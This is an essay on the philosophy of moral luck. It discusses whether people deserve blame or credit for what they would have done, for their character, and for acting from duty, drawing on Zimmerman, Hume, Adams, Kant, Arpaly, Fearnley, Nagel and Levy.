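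In a later version of the argument, Hartman stresses that Charles has no idea what he would do, and so would find Jan's resentment bewildering. This point is weaker, because people blame the dead, who cannot understand any reproach, and because Charles would know exactly what Jan meant if the angel had told him too. He might even be ashamed, but probably of something true of him now, namely how much his self-respect depends on his job. Hartman allows that Charles may be slightly blameworthy for that. He would still be much less blameworthy than a man who had lost the savings, so luck in circumstances would affect how blameworthy people are.

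Hartman concedes that the wrongness of blaming someone is only evidence that the person is not blameworthy. Enoch and Marmor rely on this point when they distinguish being blameworthy from being a proper target of other people's blame. A defender of the counterfactual view can also reject Smith's account of blame as protest. Zimmerman thinks responsibility affects a person's moral record. If blaming someone mainly means judging that record, Jan can judge that Charles has a bad one whether or not he has an attitude for her to protest against. The argument therefore depends on the claim that blame is essentially a protest.

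The actual-conduct view also needs to explain why so many people think that Thomson's two judges are on a par. Hartman adapts an explanation from the philosopher John Greco, who distinguishes what people are to blame for from how good or bad they are as people. Only one judge is to blame for taking a bribe, but he is no worse a person than the other. People easily infer "no more blameworthy" from "no worse a person". On this account, what people would have done matters to how good or bad they are, but not to what they are to blame for.

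### Giving less weight to what someone would have done

Sorensen (2014) argues in *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth* that how much praise or blame people deserve depends on both what they do and what they would have done in other situations. What they would have done in any one of those situations counts for less than what they actually do.

Sorensen defends giving extra weight to the actual situation with a case meant to keep everything else equal. Veronica and Wendy are both near a drowning toddler, hidden from them by trees. If the wind blows one way, Veronica sees the child and rescues him. If it blows the other way, Wendy does. The wind lets Veronica see him, and Sorensen thinks she deserves more praise because she is the one who was actually moved to help. Sorensen still ranks Veronica higher if the "toddler" turns out to be a large doll, so the successful rescue can't explain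 the difference. Doubt about Wendy can't explain it either, since we know what she would have done. But the case offers little to persuade someone who thinks that Thomson's judges are equal, because it has the same structure as Thomson's case and relies on the same kind of intuition.

The example of two men, Xavier and Yves, supports the claim that what people would do in unrealised situations also counts. Neither tries to save a drowning child, because the attempt would be extremely dangerous and would probably fail. Xavier would attempt the rescue in every similar situation that was less dangerous. Yves would not attempt it in any of them, even if it took only a moment's effort. If only actual conduct matters, the two men deserve the same assessment, which Sorensen finds very hard to believe.

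This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks only actual conduct counts, but it is less clear that it supports Sorensen's alternative. Yves apparently does not care about the child at all, and that is a fact about him as he stands on the bank. What he would do on other days may simply be evidence of that indifference. To show that unrealised situations count in themselves, we would need two men who care equally now and differ only in what they would do, and it is much harder to be sure how to judge them.

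Sorensen also argues that luck would matter far too much if people were judged only by what they did in the actual situation. One example is Zander, a cruel and callous man who would be kind to a stranger in exactly one situation. If that situation happens to be the actual one, it would be strange to admire him for his kindness. Oskar Schindler, the businessman who saved hundreds of his Jewish workers from the Nazis, loved risk, and Sorensen wonders whether a dull, mechanical rescue would have held his interest. Schindler also needed a moral awakening, which he might easily never have had. Sorensen concludes that Schindler deserves admiration for what he did, but somewhat less than if he would have done it in a wider range of circumstances.

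Sorensen describes the weights only roughly. The actual situation counts considerably more than any other, but a large enough share of other situations can outweigh it. Situations closer to the actual one generally count for more, although especially good or evil motives may make a more distant situation important. Sorensen suspects that closeness matters more than frequency. On this view, the emigrant would deserve some blame, though less than the officer, and Jenny would deserve very little. Even if nearly everyone would behave alike in the same situations, as some philosophers infer from psychological experiments, Sorensen could still give a higher ranking to those who actually acted well.

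Sorensen's position is open to objections from both sides. Critics who want to remove luck will ask why it is a problem that luck makes Zander look kind, but not that the wind makes Veronica more praiseworthy than Wendy. Sorensen replies that luck may have a limited role and that removing it entirely has unacceptable consequences. This is reasonable, but it leaves the limit unspecified. Defenders of the actual-conduct view will ask about Jimmy, who would break his promise in many nearby situations. Sorensen's rule seems to count these against him unless his care in avoiding them outweighs them.

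### What experiments show about ordinary judgment

This dispute depends heavily on intuitions about cases, so it would help to know how widely people share them. Most of the relevant experiments, including Kneer and Machery's, concern luck in results. Kneer and Machery found that people infer negligence from a bad outcome, which Nelkin takes to support the idea that we treat outcomes as fallible evidence of someone's state of mind. Cushman and Green instead attribute the conflict in people's reactions to two separable mental processes, and Björnsson and Persson attribute it to shifts in the perspective from which people explain an event.

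These findings support the view that results do not affect blame, but they do not favour Zimmerman over Hanna. Two equally careless drivers did the same thing, so someone who blames people only for what they did will also blame both drivers equally. To test the counterfactual view, an experiment would have to compare someone who did wrong with someone who only would have done it, like Thomson's judges. Martin and Cushman (2016) note that psychologists have studied luck in results more often than other kinds, and there is little direct evidence about blame for merely hypothetical wrongs.

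Such an experiment would be hard to interpret. If participants blamed the untempted judge less, they might doubt that he would have taken the bribe. If they blamed him just as much, they might be blaming him for already being corrupt. A version of Charles's case would be more informative, because the act would be out of character and participants would have no present vice to condemn.

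## The view that character is what deserves judgment

Anyone who blames Thomson's untempted judge for being corrupt blames him for something that is true of him now. On the character view, people ultimately deserve blame only for this kind of thing, and what they do matters because it shows what they are like.

David Hume argued in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that an action is virtuous or vicious "only as a sign of some quality or character". An action is soon over, and Hume thought that only something durable in a person could sustain our love or hatred of them. He considered actions better signs of character than words or wishes. "Virtue in rags is still virtue", he wrote, and a good man keeps both his virtue and our esteem even in a dungeon where he cannot act on it.

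Hume admits that kindness moves us more when it helps somebody, but we do not call the lucky benefactor more virtuous, just as we do not call a face less beautiful because we see it from twenty paces. We know that a change of fortune could have made the same kindness useless, so we "separate, as much as possible, the fortune from the disposition". If we corrected our feelings about vice in the same way, most of the difference we feel between the officer and the emigrant would disappear, provided they had the same vices.

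Hume may not have had lasting traits in mind. Chamberlain (2026) argues in *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and "Durable Principles of the Mind"* that for Hume a single strong desire to murder somebody can be a vice, even in a person who never felt one before and never will again. Chamberlain also thinks Hume is committed to treating a trait as nothing more than recurring feelings. The good man in the dungeon can still feel kindness. But if the emigrant never felt any urge to bully or persecute, on this reading he had no such vice, whatever he might have felt in uniform. So anyone who wants to condemn people for tendencies they have never felt needs a different account of dispositions.

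### Conduct as evidence

In "Luck and Desert" (1986), Norvin Richards used the idea that acts are evidence to address the problem of luck. As Nelkin explains the argument, what people do is often our strongest evidence of what they would do, and so of what they are like. We have a great deal of evidence about the officer and hardly any about the emigrant, so we may have no right to treat the emigrant as we treat the officer, even if both deserve the same. In Richards's words, a culprit may be "lucky or unlucky in how clear his deserts are". Similarly, a court acts correctly when it acquits a thief for lack of evidence, even though he gets less than he deserves.

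Nicholas Rescher similarly says that a would-be thief who never gets an opportunity has the same moral standing as a cousin who gets one and takes it, though their records differ. He also suggests that the law, which has good reasons to punish only the cousin, misleads us about this.

Enoch and Marmor also appeal to uncertainty, but Richards's version has an advantage. If we judge people by hypothetical acts, we can only guess what they would have done. But a trait that the emigrant has now may show in other ways, such as how he treats his servants in Buenos Aires or what he writes home about his Jewish neighbours. Enough such evidence might justify a harsh judgment of a man who never joined anything.

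The argument also implies that we should stop judging two people differently once we are sure they have the same character. Yet some people blame Thomson's bribe-taker more than his equally corrupt colleague. Richards can reply that these people confuse the scope of the bribe-taker's responsibility with its degree.

### What the emigrant shares with the officer

The character view differs from the counterfactual view, though Richards's talk of what people would have done can make them sound alike. The two views differ about Charles, who would have gambled away the family savings. Gambling on that scale would have been out of character for him, so on the character view Jan has nothing to resent. On Zimmerman's view, Charles is as blameworthy as a man who did it. The character view also directs blame at something that exists, a trait the person has now, rather than at a hypothetical act.

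Peels holds that Karl is blameworthy for being such that he would betray someone. This can be read as a judgment of Karl's character or only of what he would do, and Hartman counts it as a version of the character view. Hartman's reading is natural if Karl is callous. If Karl would have betrayed someone only because of very unusual circumstances, he is still "such that he would", but he may have no corresponding vice.

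The emigrant's guilt therefore depends on which trait would have made him serve. If it was deference to authority, he shares it with many conscientious clerks, and in a decently run firm it may do no harm. If it was cowardice, he may never have felt the fear that would have shown it. Indifference to other people's suffering is worse, because it does not depend on an occasion in the same way. A man who reads about the persecution in his newspaper and does not care is already indifferent to real people.

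Our judgment also depends on what the person would have done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* contrasts two versions of the case. If the emigrant would have gleefully shot hundreds of prisoners, we may think of him as an undiscovered monster and judge him as harshly as a guard who did it. If he would merely have refused to shelter a Jewish family, we are much less confident, since many of us might have refused too.

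Hartman reports a related worry from George Sher. People's characters are so fragmented that each of us would commit any given terrible act under some circumstances. If we are to blame for bad features of character that never show, we all seem as blameworthy as moral monsters. A defender could answer that a tendency that appears only under extraordinary pressure is a much smaller vice than one that appears at the first opportunity. But this answer also applies to the officer. If he served under pressure to which almost anybody would have yielded, his character is not much worse than average, and the character view implies that he deserves little blame for what he did in the camp. Some philosophers would go further and cite experiments to question whether people have stable traits at all.

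### Blame for states of mind nobody chose

Nobody chooses to be a coward or to despise foreigners. Adams (1985), in *Involuntary Sins*, argues that we can blame people for more than what they do voluntarily, though many people think otherwise. A man who is furious with a friend for no good reason, but never insults or shouts at him, deserves credit for his restraint, but his anger is still a moral fault. He is also to blame if it sours the friendship, even if nothing he chose to do had that effect.

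One could reply that he is to blame only for letting himself become so angry, or for not trying to stop. Enoch and Marmor say something similar about Frank's greed. Adams answers with an example in which you realise that you resent somebody who has made great sacrifices for you. If we look for an earlier choice that explains why you are to blame, we may find that you once treated her badly, but you did so because you were already ungrateful. We may find that you never fought your ingratitude, but you did not know about it because you cared more about thinking well of yourself than about the truth, and that is another fault you did not choose.

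Even trying to improve does not always earn credit. Adams imagines someone who struggles to get rid of an offensive attitude purely out of curiosity about whether it can be done. We would not admire the effort, because the motive is frivolous. The person did not choose that motive either.

Adams's hardest case is close to the emigrant's. The philosopher Alan Donagan had suggested that an officer brought up in the Hitler Youth might not be culpable for failing to understand his duty to noncombatants. Adams disagrees, arguing that such beliefs are heinous and that it is reprehensible to hold them even without any opportunity to act on them. He adds that the officer may also be a victim of his education, which gives him a special claim to mercy but does not exempt him from blame. On this view, an emigrant who had taken such beliefs to Argentina would be to blame for them there.

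Adams does not think we are to blame for every bad thing about ourselves, such as blindness or a lack of musical talent. As a tentative test, Adams suggests that we are responsible for states of mind that are directed at something and respond to information rich enough to allow "a fairly adequate ethical appreciation" of it. Hunger fails this test, and so do many of the feelings of young children. The attitudes of the officer from the Hitler Youth pass it because he knows that the noncombatants are human beings, even if nobody ever told him that they have rights.

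The test covers any contempt the emigrant feels for Jews, and also his indifference, since Adams counts the lack of a proper concern for others as a fault. The test is much harder to apply to a tendency to give in to threats if nobody has ever threatened him, because that tendency is not yet an attitude to anything. Adams therefore gives good grounds for blaming the emigrant for what he already thinks and feels, but not for a tendency that has never been triggered.

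Adams also separates blame from punishment. He thinks a state, a university or a club should punish only voluntary acts and omissions, though a wicked motive may make the punishment for an act more severe. He is unsure why punishment should be limited in this way. Michael Moore's objection to the character view, which Hartman reports, suggests one reason. If people deserved punishment simply for having a bad trait, a man who still had it after his punishment would deserve to be punished again. Adams thinks reproach can also be excessive, and that it is unmerciful to keep reproaching someone who is already struggling to change.

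None of this shows that people deserve blame only for their character. Adams thinks we are also to blame for voluntary wrongs. Someone who agrees can blame the officer and the emigrant equally for the contempt they share, and also blame the officer for what he did in the camp. The two men are equally blameworthy on the character view only if the officer's deeds add nothing to his blame.

### When the trait itself is a matter of luck

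Hartman's main objection in *Against the Character Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck* concerns Jim, a saint who acquired every virtue through long effort. A neurosurgeon picks him by lottery, kidnaps him, and replaces his values with all the vices, leaving his memories and skills intact. Jim now wants to do nasty things to people and would do them if he could get away with it. Hartman agrees that Jim has become a bad person. But it is very hard to believe that he now deserves much blame, let alone as much as someone who cultivated the same vices.

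Rescher and Thomson seem committed to this conclusion, because on their views a person can deserve blame for a character he had no part in acquiring. Adams might say that Jim, like the officer from the Hitler Youth, deserves both reproach and mercy. This answer is easier to accept for beliefs that someone grew up with than for malice implanted yesterday. Adams can at least say that a man who cultivated his vices is also to blame for cultivating them. Rescher and Thomson cannot say this without allowing that voluntary acts increase blame, and then the judge who took the bribe would be more blameworthy than the one who had no chance to.

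Jim's case shows how much luck the character view leaves in place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that luck in circumstances may merely reveal or conceal a dishonest character. But if a person is dishonest by luck, there is no further fact about him that is free from luck for his dishonesty to reveal. Hartman adds that even philosophers who accept luck in results can keep the ordinary Control Principle. Rescher and Thomson cannot, because on their view a person's blameworthiness need not depend at all on anything the person controlled.

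Richards tries to avoid this problem by saying that people deserve praise or blame for a trait only to the degree that they have voluntarily contributed to it. This clears Jim. But a judge might have become corrupt by accepting small favours as a young clerk. If he is to blame for accepting them only because doing so showed that he was already greedy, he must have contributed to his greed by some earlier act, which showed some earlier trait, and so on back to a childhood character that he had no part in making. Nobody would then be to blame for anything. If he is instead to blame for the act itself, people can deserve blame directly for what they do, and there is no reason to make an exception for the bribe.

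Hartman considers the reply that the clerk's choices are just a condition of blame for his corruption, and that he need not be to blame for the choices themselves. Hartman then asks why choices that earn no blame should matter. Richards's account of desert does not answer this question, because he thinks that to deserve blame is to deserve re-education, and a vice acquired by accident calls for re-education as much as one acquired by choice. Hartman also points to the number of New Year's resolutions that have failed by February as a sign of how little people control their characters. If they are to blame only for the parts they control, they may be to blame for very little.

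This reasoning can lead to a much broader scepticism. Galen Strawson argues that true responsibility would require people to have created themselves, which is impossible. Hartman replies in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense partly supports that requirement and partly contradicts it.

### Bad people and bad deeds

Even if we ignore where traits come from, a bad trait seems less serious than a bad deed. Lillehammer, in *Moral luck and moral performance*, compares four citizens. A and B would both help a person in danger, while C and D are cold-hearted and would not. Only A and C meet such a person, so A helps and C does nothing. Lillehammer thinks we rightly esteem A most, then B, then D, and C least. D ranks below B although neither was tested, so dispositions matter. But C ranks below D although they are equally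 cold-hearted, so conduct matters too.

Richards would say that we rank C below D only because C's coldness is more obvious to us. Lillehammer does not rule this out, and acknowledges that the argument takes our ordinary assessments at face value. The example therefore doesn't refute the character view, but defenders of that view have to explain away our ranking of C below D.

Greco distinguishes how bad people are from what they are to blame for, and Hartman adopts this distinction. It fits the two cold-hearted citizens, since C is no worse a person than D but has more to answer for. *Moral Luck: vice and culpability* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, makes the same point against the philosopher Holly Smith, who treated "more culpable" as equivalent to "a worse person". Richards can accept that C has more to answer for, if this means only that C is to blame for more things.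 Jim's case is harder for the character view because it separates badness from blame without relying on any difference in conduct.

The officer also seems to owe things that the emigrant does not. He should confess, apologise to the camp's survivors and make what amends he can, whereas an emigrant who discovers the same cowardice in himself has nobody to apologise to. A defender of the character view can reply with Bernard Williams's example, described by Nelkin, of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver should feel a special regret and might want to compensate the family. Similarly, the officer might owe more than the emigrant without being more blameworthy. But the cases differ, because the child's parents have no good reason to resent the driver, whereas the survivors have every reason to resent the officer, and it would be strange if they resented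 the emigrant just as much.

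## Doing right from duty and doing right because nothing tempted you

Thomson's untempted judge retires with a clean record because nobody ever offered him a bribe. Whether or not he deserves blame, he seems to deserve no credit for that record. The same may be true of many people who have never done anything terrible, if only a lack of opportunity stopped them.

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon raises this suspicion when he argues against justice so that Socrates will answer him. Glaucon says that people would most like to wrong others and go unpunished, and that they agree to obey laws only because their fear of being wronged is stronger than this wish. Those who act justly, he says, do so "because they have not the power to be unjust".

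Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting inwards. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon thinks a just man with such a ring would behave exactly like an unjust one. If somebody had the ring and still did no wrong, other people would praise him in public but privately think him an idiot.

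The ring removes the fear of punishment, but a just man may also enjoy the honours that come with a good name. Glaucon therefore imagines a perfectly just man whom everybody believes to be wicked until he dies. Only someone who stayed just under those conditions would prove that he wanted "to be and not to seem good".

Glaucon's conclusion does not follow from his story, even if nobody could resist the ring. A woman who returns a lost wallet may do it entirely because the owner needs the money, although the power to steal a kingdom unseen would corrupt her. Her conduct with the ring would show that her concern for others has limits, but not that she has none now.

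### Acting from duty

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), often called the *Groundwork*, Kant distinguishes acting in conformity with duty from acting from duty. An act conforms with duty if it is what duty requires, whatever the motive. A person acts from duty if they do what duty requires because duty requires it. Kant thinks only acts done from duty have moral worth, which is the credit a right act earns its agent.

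Kant's best-known example is a shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers. Honest dealing is good for business, so he may charge fair prices only out of self-interest. A harder example is a sympathetic man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy. Kant thinks his help is right and deserves encouragement, but has no moral worth. Then grief destroys the man's sympathy. He still tears himself out of his "deadly insensibility" and helps somebody simply because it is his duty, and his act has moral worth for the first time.

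The philosopher David Velleman calls this one of the most puzzling claims in the book. It suggests that a shopkeeper who longs to shortchange his customers, and refrains only because it is forbidden, has something that a contented shopkeeper lacks. On a more charitable reading, Kant introduces the grief to separate two motives that normally lead to the same act, much as Glaucon uses the ring. Kant objects that motives other than duty match morality only by chance. They sometimes lead to right acts but often to wrong ones, so he calls the match "only very contingent and precarious".

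An act without moral worth is not necessarily blameworthy. Ripstein (2008) points out in *Closing the Gap* that Kant did not hold people accountable according to the moral worth of their acts. Otherwise he would have had to treat a shopkeeper who is honest for the sake of his reputation like a dishonest one, and a man who avoids crime only out of fear like a criminal. So the untempted judge may deserve neither credit nor blame for his record.

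### Luck and a clear conscience

Kant came closer to the emigrant's case in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793). Many people, he wrote, have an easy conscience only because their conduct happened to have no bad consequences. They think well of themselves for not having committed the offences they see in others, and never ask "whether good luck should not have the credit". If they looked honestly at themselves, they might find they would have had the same vices if incapacity, temperament, upbringing, and their time and place had not kept them out of temptation. Nobody, he adds, can take credit for any of these. He considers such self-deception part of the "radical evil" in human nature, a tendency to put self-love before the moral law.

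Kant blames people for how they rank their motives now, even if that ranking never leads to an unlawful act. He does not blame them for the vices they would have had, so his view is closer to the character view, although it sounds like the counterfactual view. Unlike Adams, however, he insists that people can be to blame for the ranking only if it originated in their own freedom. He admits that we cannot understand how it did.

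Kant also did not think that bad luck in circumstances excuses anyone. He held that a man who does wrong should have refrained "whatever his temporal circumstances and entanglements". So he would not let the officer use the times he lived in as an excuse, or let the emigrant boast of his quiet life.

Right after the passage about good luck, Kant mentions a member of the British Parliament who exclaimed that every man has his price. Kant says that if everyone has some temptation that could overthrow their virtue, then nobody is righteous, and he leaves each reader to decide whether that is true. This would be a very strict standard for credit, because if a person would accept a large enough bribe in circumstances they will never face, that would count against everything good they had done.

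### How many tests must a shopkeeper pass?

Suppose honesty is good for business at the moment and three shopkeepers all charge fair prices. Anton cares only about profit. Berta thinks it is wrong to take advantage of people, but would do it to avoid bankruptcy. Carl would go bankrupt rather than take advantage of anyone.

| | Honesty is profitable | Honesty makes no difference to profit | Cheating pays and nobody could find out | Honesty would mean bankruptcy |
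|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anton | honest | could go either way | cheats | cheats |
| Berta | honest | honest | honest | cheats |
| Carl | honest | honest | honest | honest |

Everyone agrees that Anton earns no credit. The hard case is Berta, who is honest in three of the four conditions.

In "What Kant Might Have Said" (1979), Richard Henson found two ideas of moral worth in Kant. One resembles a citation for bravery in battle, which a soldier earns by overcoming opposition. On this model even Carl earns nothing today, because he has no temptation to overcome. The other resembles a report on a soldier's fitness. On this model a person earns credit if the motive of duty was present and would have been enough on its own. Both Berta and Carl qualify, since both would be honest if honesty made no difference to profit.

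Barbara Herman objected in 1981 that the fitness model still allows credit for acts that are right by luck. Berta's concern for fairness is enough when profit is neutral, but if profit strongly favored cheating, the same motives would lead her to cheat. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, gives the example of a politician who volunteers at a food bank, partly to relieve suffering and partly to help her career. She would stay at home if the press were going to call her a hypocrite for volunteering at a food bank that her own welfare reforms had made necessary.

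Benjamin Ferguson has pointed out that one could use a milder test and imagine that volunteering had no effect on the politician's career. Fearnley prefers the harder test of asking what the politician would do if volunteering hurt her career. This is fair because the politician treats her career as a reason to volunteer.

Herman thought that how someone would act in other circumstances bears on their character and not on the worth of this act, so people need not pass the harder test to earn credit. An act has moral worth if duty is the primary motive the person actually acts on, even if other motives are present. Berta can therefore earn credit today if she sets her prices because they are fair, while noticing that they are also profitable. But it is hard to say what makes fairness her primary motive when either motive would have been enough. The natural way to find out is to ask what she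 would have done without one of them.

### Caring about what makes an act right

Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* (2002) that reliability cannot be what earns credit. If an invisible hand ensured that pursuing profit always led to right acts, Anton, who pursues profit, would be reliably honest. His honesty would still seem accidental, just as someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal picks a great novel by accident. Anton's reasons have nothing to do with what makes honesty right.

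Arpaly holds that people deserve credit for a right act if they do it for the reasons that make it right. Wanting to do right is not enough. In her example, Ron, an extremist, wants to kill Tamara but refrains because he thinks it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew, though not wrong to kill in general. He tries to do the right thing and succeeds, but he deserves no credit, because Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes killing her wrong.

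Wanting to do right is not necessary either. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is theft. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and that is a good reason to help him even though Huck does not recognise it as one.

People deserve more credit the more deeply they care about such reasons. Arpaly compares three people who give to charity. The first would help others even when severely depressed. The second helps as long as she has no serious troubles. The third gives on a whim one Sunday morning because a charity calls and her credit card happens to be near the bed. All three may act for good reasons, but they differ in how much they care.

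What someone would do under pressure is therefore an imperfect sign of how much they care. Arpaly remarks that "in a comfortable climate, one may be a fair-weather friend for many years". If such a friend cheerfully informs on you when the Nazis come to power, his betrayal may be unpredictable but still in character. His feelings and what he noticed might have shown earlier how little he cared, since people who care about others tend to notice their distress.

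Arpaly applies the same reasoning to blame. If a right act requires an extraordinary degree of concern, someone who fails to do it shows hardly any indifference. Morality may have required people to hide Jews from the Nazis, but on this account those who did not dare were not especially blameworthy. This reasoning excuses a frightened bystander more readily than a camp officer, who took an active part in the crimes.

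Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, likewise holds that a right act has moral worth if the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that justify it. Markovits denies that the agent must also be disposed to act well in other circumstances. If a fanatical dog-lover risks his life to save strangers, the rescue is no less admirable because he would have abandoned them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same time. An act is also no less worthy because the agent would not have done it if it had required a greater sacrifice. So Berta earns credit for her fair prices today, whatever she would have done if she had faced bankruptcy.

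Markovits thinks the credit people deserve can depend on what the people judging them would have done, though not on what they themselves would have done. On this view, an act is heroic if most of those judging it would not have had the moral strength to do it. Fearnley replies that a dangerous rescue by Wonder Woman doesn't become less praiseworthy if Superman would have done the same.

### Knowing what is right and trying to do it

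Other philosophers think that Arpaly and Markovits still give credit for doing the right thing by accident. Suppose a child who does not know the rules of chess likes to see a king under attack with no way of escape, and moves her pieces accordingly. She aims at what makes a position checkmate, but she is not trying to win, and it seems to be luck that she does. Huck may do the right thing by luck in the same way.

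Paulina Sliwa (2016) argues that a right act has moral worth only if the agent wants to do what is right and knows that the act is right. If a belief based on a racist principle cannot be knowledge, this explains why Ron earns no credit. Johnson King's *Trying to Act Rightly* (2018) emphasises trying, and Johnson King has since written a book, *Praiseworthiness* (Blog of the APA, *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, 2025). On both views, Huck deserves no credit for doing the right thing as such, because he thinks he is doing wrong. Many readers find that hard to accept, and supporters of Arpaly's view consider its treatment of Huck one of its main advantages.

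Defenders of Arpaly's view have replied to the charge of accident. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, appeals to conditional reasons, which presumably means that a person who responds properly to a reason would also respond to the conditions under which it applies. *One Desire Too Many* argues that the charge rests on a misunderstanding of how moral worth relates to luck.

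This dispute concerns whether it is an accident that what a person wants to do is right. It can also be an accident that the person faced no stronger temptation to do otherwise, and knowing what is right does not remove that luck. Berta may charge fair prices because she knows they are right, and still give in when bankruptcy threatens. Sliwa accepts this, writing that "some contingency must be compatible with moral praiseworthiness". Otherwise, only someone who could resist every temptation would deserve any credit.

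### Which other circumstances count

Many people believe that an act that is right by accident earns no credit, and that credit for an act does not depend on how the person would have acted in other circumstances. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, argues that neither Kantians nor their rivals can fully respect both beliefs, because an act is non-accidental only if the agent would also have acted well in some other circumstances. Isserow concludes that we must reconsider which kind of accident matters. For example, Isserow thinks devoted parents who make great sacrifices for their children deserve praise for those sacrifices, even though they would also favour their children when this was wrong.

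Asking what someone would do in different circumstances is most useful when two motives lead to the same act. Asking what Anton would do if honesty stopped paying shows that he cares only about profit. The same question misleads when the new circumstances make the right act much harder. Berta would give in if she faced bankruptcy, but that does not prove she is indifferent to fairness now. The question can also mislead when a bad motive would still lead to the right act, as in Arpaly's invisible-hand world. To choose a test that reveals someone's motives, we already need some idea of which motives deserve credit.

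Fearnley proposes that people earn credit if they do the right thing for the right reasons and would also do so in a range of *normal* circumstances, meaning ones that are both usual and in keeping with how things are supposed to be. The more of these they would act well in, the more credit they earn. Aisha runs a marathon for charity, but would have dropped out if she had broken her ankle at the start. A loose shoelace could easily have caused this, but a broken ankle is not a normal circumstance, so the possibility does not reduce her credit. Fearnley sets aside the dog-lover's choice between his dog and the strangers for a similar reason.

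This is more plausible than requiring Carl's firmness of everyone, but it makes moral judgment depend on luck again. If Berta's shop is in a prosperous town, bankruptcy is an abnormal possibility and her willingness to cheat hardly counts, but in a town where most shops are failing, the same willingness would count heavily against her. Sorensen's view, on which actual conduct counts most and nearby possibilities count for something, has a similar problem, because where people live affects which possibilities are nearby.

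Fearnley also compares two colleagues, Kirke and Lola, who each give a £500 bonus to UNICEF for good reasons. Fearnley gives each motive a number for its strength. Kirke's concern for others, at 50, barely outweighs his wish to keep the money, at 49, so he donates only after hours of painful pacing. Lola's concern is weaker, at 40, but she is not tempted. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that credit depends on the strength of concern that an act displays, which seems to favour Kirke. Fearnley thinks it would be unfair to give Lola less credit because she had no temptation to overcome, and proposes considering how easily each might have failed.

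Whether Kirke or Lola is more dependable depends on what we change. If hunger makes keeping the money more attractive to both by 2 points, Kirke keeps his bonus, because 51 is more than 50, while Lola still gives hers away. But if Lola felt Kirke's original temptation of 49, it would outweigh her concern of 40, and she would keep the money. She is more dependable only if we treat her lack of temptation as part of her and not as part of her luck. Fearnley suggests that people may deserve credit for having learned to control selfish desires. That would justify praising Lola if she had learned to do so, but Fearnley thinks she deserves just as much credit if she is usually ungenerous and happens to feel an urge to give that day. Kant would ask whether the credit in that case should go to good luck.

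Fearnley ends with a version in which a ceiling collapse kills Lola just before she clicks to donate. Lola gets no credit on Fearnley's account because she never donated, but Fearnley wonders whether that is too harsh and whether credit requires acting well in the actual world at all. Kant held that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing, as long as it is an effort to use every means in its power and not a mere wish. Lola would meet this condition, since she had decided to give and was already at the keyboard, whereas the judge whom nobody tried to bribe never had to make such a decision.

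## Doubts about blaming anyone, and about who may blame

Readers of the story of the officer and the emigrant may well wonder what they would have done in Germany, and suspect that they would have served too. Some philosophers respond by doubting that anyone, including the officer, deserves blame. Others think the officer is as guilty as he seemed, but doubt that people who would have done the same are entitled to blame him.

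### Taking away luck until nothing is left

Nagel reaches the sceptical conclusion by applying the Control Principle repeatedly. If the officer orders a shooting, whether anyone dies depends partly on things he does not control, so we set the deaths aside and judge only his decision. But he made that decision with a temperament he largely did not choose, so we set aside his callousness or his deference to authority. He would never have faced the decision if the Nazis had not come to power, so we cannot hold facing it against him either. Only a bare act of will remains, and if earlier events produced that too, he did not control it. The area in which anyone really acts, and so can be judged, seems to shrink to "an extensionless point".

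We could still say that the shooting was terrible and that it would have been better if such a man had never lived. But Nagel thinks that to blame the man is to judge him, not to regret that he existed. Once we see his act as one event in a long series, we can deplore it, but we no longer see a person to blame for it.

Nagel does not recommend that we stop blaming people. He thinks our judgments come back as soon as we stop thinking about the argument, because we cannot see our own lives only from the outside. A man who is ashamed of his cowardice does not regard it as something that merely happened to him, and we see other people as having selves like our own. Nagel suspects that this conflict has no solution. Hartman therefore separates him from Galen Strawson, who accepts that nobody is responsible.

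### Levy's dilemma

Neil Levy also accepts the sceptical conclusion, arguing in *Hard Luck* (2011) that nobody has free will or deserves praise or blame. He argues from luck, whereas many sceptics argue from determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. He writes, "It is not ontology that rules out free will, it is luck" (quoted in Bailey's review of the book).

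Levy's definition of luck, like Peels's, requires that the event fail to happen in many nearby possible worlds. For Levy, the more the event matters to the person, the fewer such worlds are needed. Levy adds a second definition for traits that a person may always have had. Such a trait is a matter of luck if it matters to the person, they have no direct control over it, and it is uncommon enough in the relevant group of people. Someone born with a severe disability can therefore be unlucky even if there is no possible world in which they lack it. This lets Levy count as luck the essential traits that Zimmerman could not deal with.

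Levy's main argument, which he calls the luck pincer, combines luck in constitution with present luck. Present luck is luck at or around the moment of choice, including features of the situation that influence the choice and that the person does not control. If the officer accepted his post because he was the sort of man who defers to authority, his choice came from traits he had by luck. If his traits left the matter open and he accepted because a persuasive friend happened to visit that morning, present luck made the difference. Levy concludes that the officer does not deserve blame in either case. Even if the officer made himself deferential by his earlier choices, the same dilemma applies to those choices.

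One objection is that people can control what they do even if luck shaped their characters. In an example of Hartman's that Hill retells in *What's Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?*, Jane grew up in a family of thieves, approves of stealing, and has direct control when she steals a neighbour's wallet. In *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck*, Levy (2019) agrees that she has this control, but answers that luck can undermine responsibility without reducing control. He admits that he can only point to clear cases and common intuitions to explain why, and thinks those who say that responsibility requires control are in the same position.

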